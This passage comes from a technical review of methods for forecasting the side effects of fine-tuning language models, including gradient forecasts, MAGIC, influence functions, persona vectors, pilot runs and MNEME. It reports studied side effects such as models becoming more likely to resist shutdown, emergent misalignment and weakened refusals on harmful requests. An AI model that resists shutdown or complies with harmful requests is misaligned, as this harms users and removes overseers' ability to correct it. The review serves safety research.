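Gradients from the starting weights were no more useful than choosing data at random. Gradients from Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had already fine-tuned on other data, also gave an average of 46.2. The warm-up seems to need data similar to what the method will choose from.

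But the warm-up also changed how the gradients were scored and how many sets were used. The original model had no stored averages for Adam, so Xia and colleagues scored its gradients as if training would use plain gradient descent. They also had only one set of gradients from the original model, compared with four from the warm-up, one from each epoch.

The paper's other experiments give a rough idea of how much these differences mattered. After a warm-up on all the data, the plain formula scored 49.7 and the Adam formula 50.5, a difference of 0.8 points. After a warm-up on 5% of the data, using one set of gradients instead of four lowered the average score from 49.3 to 47.8. If the two effects add up, the plain formula with one set of gradients would score about 47.0 after a warm-up, less than a point above the score from the starting weights. The extra sets are available only because of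 the warm-up, so they are part of its benefit. But these results suggest that measuring gradients at several points in training may matter more than the first move away from the starting weights.

The result also does not prove that the eNTK changed. LESS uses gradients of the loss, which include the residuals. Before the warm-up, many of the residuals may come from the unfamiliar format of the instructions. Once the model has learned the format, the remaining gradient may depend more on an example's content. The early gradients could therefore predict poorly because the residuals changed, even if the eNTK stayed constant. Xia and colleagues suggest a shift in the type of input or training dynamics as possible causes, but do not settle the cause.

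Gradients from the starting weights did better at finding harmless-looking examples that weaken refusals, but that test was easier for the reasons given earlier.

### Predicting the effect of removing data

Data attribution provides a stricter test of predictions. Each training example $i$ has a data weight $w_i$ that multiplies its loss, so a weight of 1 keeps the example and 0 removes it. Let $F(w)$ be some output of the trained model, such as its loss on a test question. An attribution method is meant to predict $F(w)$ without training a new model for every choice of $w$.

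The usual measure of success is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). To calculate it, researchers:

1. remove many different random subsets of the training data, for example 1% each time;
2. retrain the model without each subset and measure the output;
3. use the attribution method to predict the same outputs;
4. calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the measurements.

A score of 1 means the method put the subsets in the right order, and 0 means it did no better than chance. The score measures only ranking, so a method whose predictions are all ten times too small can still score 1.

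Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, introduced a method that predicts the effect of removing data with a first-order formula:

$$F(w) \approx F(\mathbf{1}) + \sum_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial w_i}\,(w_i-1)$$

The formula takes derivatives at the full dataset, where every data weight is 1. It assumes that the output is linear in the data weights, not in the model's weights. Even if training takes the model along a sharply curved path, removing a few examples may shift that path only slightly, so the shift can be nearly linear in the data weights.

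The three-weight model from the previous section shows the difference. With a target of 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, its output on the observed input after two steps is

$$F(w) = 1 + 0.04\,w^2 - 0.004\,w^3$$

where $w$ is the data weight of the single training example. At the usual weight of 1, the output is 1.036. Gradients from the starting weights predict no effect at all. The derivative with respect to the data weight is 0.068, so reducing that weight by 1% should lower the output by 0.00068, which is almost exactly right. Removing the example completely is a much larger change. The formula then predicts a fall of 0.068, but the real fall is 0.036.

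To get the derivatives, MAGIC has to work backwards through the whole training run, one step at a time, starting with the gradient of the final output. At each step it calculates how much each example in the batch affected the output, and how the output depended on the model's state before that step. An example's score is the sum of its effects over all the steps.

### MAGIC, TRAK and EK-FAC

Ilyas and Engstrom compared MAGIC with two methods that need less computation. TRAK (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) compresses the gradients with random projections and linearises the model around its final weights, so it uses gradient similarities from the end of training instead of the start. EK-FAC calculates influence functions, estimating the curvature of the loss with Kronecker products, which build a very large matrix from much smaller ones.

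With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 for ResNet-9, a small image classifier, and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a Google model fine-tuned with LoRA on about 300,000 instruction examples. Of the two existing methods tested, the better one scored 0.25 for ResNet-9, and neither did better than guessing for Gemma-2B. MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size, whereas the other two methods' predictions had to be rescaled to fit on the same graph. Results were similar for GPT-2 after four epochs of fine-tuning on Wikipedia text.

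The comparison put TRAK and EK-FAC at a disadvantage because both are designed to predict the average result over many runs with different random seeds. Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the seed and the order of the data, and asked how removing examples would have changed that particular run. Some of that change depends on the seed and the data order, and a prediction of the average cannot capture it.

MAGIC became less accurate as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more of the data, up to 20%. It requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights must not change the derivatives much. Many standard training recipes fail this condition. For the language models, Ilyas and Engstrom added a small constant to Adam's formula to keep the derivatives from becoming enormous.

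Another limitation is that each prediction needs its own pass back through training, which takes three to five times as much computation as the training run itself. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) proposes reducing the computation by estimating the scores for many predictions from a limited number of passes.

Like the attribution scores for emergent misalignment, MAGIC needs a completed run, so it can forecast only a second run with slightly different data.

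### What do influence functions estimate?

Statisticians developed influence functions to calculate how the best-fitting model would change if one data point counted for slightly more. For a model at the minimum of its training loss, the effect on an output $F$ is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial w_i} = -\,\nabla_\theta F^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. The formula works well when the loss has a single minimum and training reaches it. Language models usually stop before reaching a minimum, and $H$ may then have no inverse. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, cite four studies that found influence functions inaccurate for modern networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, also concludes that the original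 form performs poorly in practice.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that these methods estimate something other than the result of retraining. In practice, researchers replace $H$ with $G + \lambda I$, where $G$ is the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian that never has negative curvature, and $\lambda$ is a positive constant. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that this version gives the exact influence for a different problem, the proximal Bregman response function:

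$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} D_j(\theta,\theta^s) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2 \;+\; \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)$$

Here $\theta^s$ denotes the trained model's weights and $N$ is the number of training examples. $D_j$ is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the output on training example $j$ has moved. For a language model's usual loss, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions. The problem is therefore to change the trained model so that it fits example $i$ slightly better, while keeping its weights and its predictions on the training data close to what they were.

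According to *Measuring Stochastic Data Complexity with Boltzmann Influence Functions* (2024), influence functions approximate the solution to this problem more closely than they approximate retraining. A low datamodeling score is therefore evidence that influence functions predict retraining badly, but they may still describe small changes to a finished model well.

This second problem is closer to fine-tuning in that both start from a trained model and add new data. If $\lambda$ is very large, $G$ hardly matters and the influence is the inner product of two gradients divided by $\lambda$, which is the one-step forecast. With a smaller $\lambda$, the penalty on changed predictions has more effect. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty, so influence functions could underestimate its side effects.

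### Longer runs and higher learning rates

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, studied how errors build up over a run. They removed one example from one training step, continued the run as before, and measured the change in a test loss at the end. The first-order prediction under plain gradient descent is

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_o \approx \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_o(\theta_T)^{\top}\Big[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta H_t)\Big]\nabla\mathcal{L}_u(\theta_s)$$

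where $s$ is the step from which they removed the example, $\mathcal{L}_u$ is the loss on that example and $\mathcal{L}_o$ is the test loss. The expression in brackets follows the effect through all the later steps, using the curvature $H_t$ at each one. A forecast from the starting weights leaves out the brackets and takes both gradients at $\theta_0$.

They derived a matching formula for AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and compared the two formulas on models trained with AdamW. The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects.

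| Model and data | Learning rate | AdamW formula | Plain formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Using the wrong optimizer's formula roughly halved the correlation. For the Llama model, reducing the learning rate twelvefold raised the correlation from 0.28 to 0.67. In experiments on small image classifiers, predictions were worse for examples removed early in the run, because more steps remained for errors to build up.

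These correlations are lower than MAGIC's, but the tests differ. Deng and colleagues approximated the curvature and predicted the tiny effect of one example in one step. For MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom calculated the derivatives exactly and removed 1% of the data at a time.

Exact derivatives do not guarantee accurate forecasts over long runs. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to models with 86 and 152 million weights that learned arithmetic from scratch. In the 86-million-weight model, the derivatives grew by 0.4 to 0.5% at each step back through the run. Over 30,518 steps, even 0.4% compounds to a factor of more than $10^{52}$, which is too large for a 32-bit number, and nearly 45% of the scores overflowed.

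Limiting the size of the derivatives prevented the overflow, but the datamodeling scores in two runs were then only 0.22 and 0.17. Each score came from 12 retrained models. With so few models, chance often produces correlations of about 0.3 in either direction, so the test cannot rule out a modest real correlation.

MAGIC worked well over shorter periods. Lee and colleagues started the larger model from four saved points and used it to predict the effect of removing data over the next 100 steps. The median score was at least 0.99 for three of the points and at least 0.86 for the fourth, saved when the model had just begun to solve the test problems. In the smaller model, the score fell to −0.08 when they extended the period to 400 steps. They used smaller batches in the longer periods, so the length may not be the only cause.

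The same retraining tests included the simplest forecast, the inner product of gradients from a single saved point. Its datamodeling score was near zero, while MAGIC scored between 0.57 and 0.99. This is a poor result for forecasts that do not follow the training run, even over a short period. However, these models were learning a skill from scratch, which probably changes the features more than most fine-tuning does. A plain inner product also ignores how the optimizer rescales the gradient. The ranking test for GRPO described earlier gave a better result, but its forecasts covered only one update.

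### Do the scores apply to another run?

A forecast for one run is of limited use if a different random seed would change it. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers. The correlations between the resulting rankings were near zero (−0.01 to 0.09). Scores from repeated runs agreed much better in the bad-advice experiments on emergent misalignment, perhaps because those runs all started from the same pretrained model.

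Scores computed from one model's gradients do not always apply to another model. Xia and colleagues found that data chosen with gradients from small Pythia models was no better than random data for training Llama-2-7B.

Broader patterns were more stable in Lee and colleagues' experiments. Two of the four kinds of arithmetic text in the training data, worked examples and simple facts such as "88 * 2 = 176", had unusually large effects in every run. They supplied more than twice their share of both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks.

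Adding up the scores would still have given a misleading forecast for a whole category. The average score for worked examples was close to zero because the helpful and harmful blocks nearly cancelled. But when Lee and colleagues removed all the worked examples for eight epochs, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of random data. The worked examples had the same format as the test problems, so the model may have needed them for the format as much as for the arithmetic. A high datamodeling score on random subsets therefore does not guarantee that a method can predict the effect of removing one kind of data completely.

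### The tests side by side

The table lists the main tests, starting with those that need the least information from the training run.

| Test | Gradients from | Model and training | What it predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malladi and colleagues, kernel regression | Starting weights | RoBERTa-base, 14 tasks, about 1,000 to 12,000 steps | Accuracy on the task trained on | At least 90% of fine-tuning's score on 12 tasks |
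| Xia and colleagues, no warm-up | Starting weights | Llama-2-7B, four epochs on 5% of the data | Which examples are most useful | 46.2, compared with 46.0 for random choice |
| Lee and colleagues, inner product | One saved point | 86 and 152 million weights, short periods | Ranking of data removals | Correlation near 0 |
| Malladi and colleagues, linearised model | Starting weights, with the final weights known | RoBERTa-base, as above | Accuracy on the task trained on | About 93% of the improvement on SST-2, 26% on SNLI |
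| Xia and colleagues, with warm-up | Four points in a warm-up run | Llama-2-7B, as above | Which examples are most useful | 49.3, compared with 46.0 for random choice |
| Ilyas and Engstrom, TRAK and EK-FAC | Trained model | Gemma-2B with LoRA | Ranking of data removals | No better than guessing |
| Deng and colleagues, AdamW formula | Whole run | Llama 3.2 1B on Alpaca | Ranking of single examples | Correlation 0.28 to 0.67 |
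| Ilyas and Engstrom, MAGIC | Whole run | Gemma-2B with LoRA | Ranking and size of effects | Correlation 0.97 |
| Lee and colleagues, MAGIC | Whole period | 152 million weights, 100 steps | Ranking of data removals | Correlation 0.86 to 0.99 |
| Lee and colleagues, MAGIC | Whole run | 86 million weights, 30,518 steps | Ranking of data removals | Correlation 0.17 to 0.22 |

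## How do gradient forecasts compare with other ways of anticipating side effects?

A gradient forecast needs the model's weights, the training data and some test answers written in advance. The main alternatives differ in what they need and how long they take to produce a result.

| Approach | What it needs | When the answer comes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients at the starting weights | Weights, data, test answers | Before training | Effects that depend on feature change |
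| Projecting the data onto a trait's direction | Weights, data, a named trait | Before training | Unnamed traits, and effects of data unlike the test prompts |
| Asking a language model to read the data | Samples of the data | Before training | Effects with no visible cue in the text |
| Short probe run | Weights, data, hundreds of past runs | After about 100 steps | Everything except the score it was built to predict |
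| Small pilot model | A smaller model, data, behaviour tests | After the pilot | Effects that appear only in the larger model |
| Recalculated gradients | Weights saved during training, data, test answers | During training | Changes after the last recalculation |
| Comparing internal features | The models before and after training | After training | Changes that ordinary text rarely triggers |

### Projecting data onto a trait

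In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy or "evil". To forecast how a training example will affect a trait, they calculate the projection difference:

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{pd}} = v^{\top}\big[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\big]$$

Here $v$ is the persona vector, $a$ is the activation at one layer, $y$ is the training answer and $y'$ is the model's own answer to the same prompt. Suppose a training answer has a projection of 5 on the "evil" direction. If the model's own answer has a projection of 4.8, the model already answers that way and training should change little. If its own answer has a projection of −1, the difference is 6 and the example is more worrying.

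*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) describes the correlations between these projections and later changes in behaviour as strong. A strong correlation is enough to rank datasets by risk. However, the projection has no natural unit, so it must be calibrated on past runs before it can forecast the size of a change.

The projection difference is closely related to a gradient forecast. Kowal and colleagues start with the first-order effect of a training example on the trait's activation for a test prompt:

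$$\mathcal{I}_v = v^{\top} M\,\nabla_a \mathcal{L}$$

The matrix $M$ is a kernel like the eNTK, but it links the activations on the two inputs instead of their logits. They first replace $M$ with the identity matrix. This removes the similarity between the training and test inputs, so a bad training answer about arithmetic counts as much towards an evil test answer about politics as an evil training answer about politics would. They then replace the loss gradient with the difference in activations, which is a plausible analogy but not a derivation.

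Projections should therefore work less well when the training data are unlike the test prompts, as Kowal and colleagues found in the experiments described below.

Persona vectors may be more stable than gradients. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took vectors from early in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B and found that they could still steer the finished chat model. Projections onto these vectors may still become less accurate as forecasts, because how far each training example moves the model along a direction can change even if the direction keeps its meaning.

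### Simulating training with activations

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, also use activations but don't need a vector for each trait. They average the model's activations over the training examples, add a multiple of this average to its activations while it answers test questions, and count how often the behaviour appears. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target as its favourite. The training data had been filtered to remove any visible reference to the target.

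| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts are close. The third has the right direction but is far too low, and the fourth has the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues also tried a range of multiples and reported the best result, which a forecaster could not pick out without knowing the outcome.

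Gradient forecasts did worse at comparing datasets for safety. The method predicted more unsafe answers from two sets of harmless instructions than from two sets of code, but both code datasets produced slightly more. In the four cases timed, the method took 10% to 27% as much GPU time as fine-tuning.

### Short probes and pilot models

Another way to predict what a full training run would do is to run a small part of it first. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes each planned run by 24 features. Fourteen come from the dataset, such as its size and the share of near-duplicates, and ten come from a 100-step probe run, such as how steadily the loss falls. A model made of decision trees, fitted to past runs, predicts a score from these features.

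The researchers collected more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and predicted accuracy on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. On 370 held-out runs, the root-mean-square error was 1.47 percentage points, and 95.1% of predictions were within 3 points of the true score. Using the dataset features alone raised the error to 3.50 points, so the probe was worth the roughly eight minutes it took on average. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a new predictor fitted to fewer runs, the error was 5.02 points.

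These are some of the most accurate forecasts of fine-tuning results, but they predict task performance, not side effects. Luo and colleagues warn that their method is not a safety filter. One could fit the same kind of predictor to a measure of deception, but that would require hundreds of past runs scored for it. Chen and colleagues built a collection of this kind for their work on alignment forecasting, with 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes.

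A pilot run trains a smaller model on the same data and tests it directly for side effects. Training a model with 1.7 billion weights takes roughly an eighth of the compute per token of training one with 14 billion, but the larger model may not behave the same way.

The best evidence comes from Ye and colleagues, who searched for datasets with surprising side effects in Qwen3-1.7B and found 6,575, each with about 150 examples. They trained five other models on every dataset. The side effect also appeared in Qwen3-14B for 82% of the datasets, and in all five models for 72%. Side effects that were harder to foresee were less likely to carry over. When three language models had all failed to identify the side effect from the data, it appeared in all five models for 53% of datasets, compared with 84% when they had identified it correctly.

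These figures measure how often a side effect seen in a small model also appears in a larger one. They don't measure how often a small model misses a side effect that a larger one shows, because every dataset in the collection had already affected the small model. The bird-name experiments showed that such misses do happen. A side effect also counted as carrying over if it was significantly more common than before training, even if its size differed greatly between the two models. Some of the datasets did not reproduce their side effect when Ye and colleagues trained on them again, so part of the disagreement between models may be due to chance.

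The early part of a fine-tuning run may also help to forecast the rest. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports a "probit-linear" relationship between how well a model learns a behaviour in training and how far the behaviour spreads to other subjects. This means the two rates lie roughly on a straight line after the probit function converts each percentage into a position on a bell curve (16% becomes about −1, 50% becomes 0 and 98% becomes about 2).

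Suppose the line has a slope of 0.5 and passes through −2 when the trained behaviour is at 0. The model then shows the side effect 2.3% of the time when it shows the trained behaviour half the time, and 16% of the time when the trained behaviour reaches 98%. A developer who had measured a few early points could foresee this rise, but someone looking only at the raw percentages might think the side effect was negligible. In the full-model settings tested, changing the training settings or adding regularisation generally could not limit the spread without also limiting what the model learned. Restricting the updates to later layers did reduce the spread.

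### Recalculating gradients during training

If feature change makes the starting gradients out of date, a forecaster can recalculate the gradients at checkpoints during the run. In the three-weight model described earlier, the forecast from the starting weights is zero. After one step, the gradients on the two inputs have an inner product of 0.2. The remaining error on the training input is 1.8, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the forecast for the next step is a rise of 0.1 × 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.036, which exactly matches the actual rise.

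A real model might need a few recalculations or many. In Mistral-Small-24B, the link between insecure code and misaligned answers was found after training but not before. It wasn't measured during training, so it's unclear how early a recalculation would have given a warning.

The compute a gradient forecast needs depends on what the developer wants to know. Calculating an example's gradient takes about as much compute as training on it once, so scoring a whole dataset at four saved points takes about as much as four epochs of training, which may be more than the planned run. Xiao and Aranguri needed 128 hours on an H100 GPU to apply LESS, which uses several saved points, to 378,341 preference pairs.

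Forecasting the effect of the dataset as a whole takes much less compute. Training already calculates the updates, so the developer only has to calculate the gradient of each test behaviour at each saved point and compare it with the recent updates. However, this forecasts only the next part of the run. The developer could also test the saved model directly, so the gradients are useful mainly if they can predict a behaviour before it becomes visible.

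### Comparing models after training

*Reviving Your MNEME* describes MNEME, a method that looks for changes after fine-tuning without anyone specifying them in advance. It runs about 200 million tokens of general text through the original and fine-tuned models, and trains a "cross-coder" to describe both sets of activations using one list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It then finds the features that became stronger or weaker and uses a language model to describe each one in words.

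The experimenters tried it in three scenarios:

- They made models forget knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction, which can also damage their knowledge of ordinary biology and chemistry.
- They trained a model on insecure code, which can cause emergent misalignment.
- They trained a chat model on harmless instructions, or on ten examples that taught absolute obedience, both of which can weaken refusals.

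The headline accuracy of "up to 95%" comes from the first scenario. It measures how well the subjects of the changed features matched the MMLU subjects in which the models' scores fell. Only subjects on the benchmark counted, so the figure does not measure what share of all side effects MNEME would find.

In the other two scenarios, the experimenters checked whether the strengthened features matched harmful instructions or answers. The paper gives two accuracy figures for emergent misalignment, 50% and 68.2%. The second figure equals the recall, and precision was 100%. This is possible only if the test contained no negative cases, so a method that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The results for harmless instructions have the same pattern, and MNEME's score of 92.9% was slightly below the 94.1% that GPT-4o scored by guessing from the type of fine-tuning alone.

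### Head-to-head tests

No published test appears to compare starting-weight gradients with persona vectors, pilot runs and MNEME on the same side effects. In the closest comparison from the starting weights, by He and colleagues, neither gradients nor hidden states did better on every dataset. Two other studies compared gradients with activations on the same data, but took the target behaviour from a model that had already been trained.

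Kowal and colleagues used four datasets that each mixed good and bad examples: medical advice, political opinions, code and school maths. They ranked the examples with each method, removed some and trained new models. In Qwen2.5-7B, filtering with projections reduced "evil" answers more than filtering with influence functions when the training data were medical advice or opinions, but it was less reliable for maths mistakes. The simplest projection, which leaves out the model's own answer, sometimes failed completely on maths. A hybrid that calculates the gradient of the persona vector's activation did best overall for the "evil" trait. For 1,000 examples, the projection difference took 142 seconds and influence functions took 1,161 seconds, excluding the time needed to estimate the curvature.

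Xiao and Aranguri studied a side effect of the ordinary DPO training of OLMo 2 7B. The model learned to comply with some harmful requests when they came with a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". They ranked the preference pairs by LESS gradients, by activations or by a language model's toxicity ratings, then removed the highest-ranked pairs and repeated the training. The table gives the rate of harmful answers, which was 7.6% when they removed no pairs.

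| Pairs removed | Random | Gradients | Activations | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 6.8% | 3.8% | 5.1% | 3.5% |
| 12,000 | 8.2% | 3.1% | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| 30,000 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 2.9% | 3.6% |

Gradients did better than activations for the smallest removal and worse for the largest. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradients become noisy for examples less like the target. This is possible, but the error estimates cover variation between prompts, not between training runs, and the random removals differed by 1.5 points. When Xiao and Aranguri swapped the preferred and rejected answers instead of removing the pairs, gradients did much better at 12,000 pairs. The difference in cost is clearer. Activations cost about $30, gradients about $320 and the language model about $500.

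### Who chooses the behaviours to test?

A gradient forecast covers only the test answers that someone has written. Persona vectors require someone to name a trait, and a pilot run reveals only what its tests measure. To find the OLMo 2 side effect, a tester would have had to think of including the extra instruction, because the model still refused the same harmful requests without it.

Even people who study side effects can miss them. Ye and colleagues designed each dataset to produce one behaviour, and later found that most produced others too. Of the 64 datasets in their human study, 67% made the model more likely to resist being shut down, although only eight were designed to. They found this by testing for the other behaviours on their list, so any effects outside it remain unmeasured.

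Gradient methods can make it practical to test a long list of behaviours, because the forecaster can calculate the training gradients once and compare them with the gradient of each new behaviour. But a longer list produces more false alarms. If 1,000 behaviours don't change and the method wrongly flags 5% of them, the developer has 50 false warnings to investigate. The one-step formula also gives a forecast for every possible next token, so in principle a forecaster could supply only prompts and see which words gain most. Someone would still have to choose the prompts, and a list of likelier first words may not reveal much about a long answer.

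Language models can suggest side effects without being given a list of candidates. Ye and colleagues asked one to read each dataset and make four guesses. For 19% of the datasets, none of the guesses matched the intended behaviour. Such guesses are useful ideas to test with gradients or a pilot run, but developers most need help with the datasets on which the model failed.

Methods used after training require even less advance knowledge of which behaviours to look for. MNEME can find changed features without a list of behaviours, but only if its input text activates them. Xiao and Aranguri discovered the OLMo 2 side effect by sampling real users' prompts at random, finding how training had changed the model's answers, and grouping the changes by their similarity to the training pairs. One group contained harmful requests that the model now obeyed, and others contained bold headings and longer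 replies to greetings. The method needed answers from the trained model, and a person still had to read the groups and decide which ones mattered.
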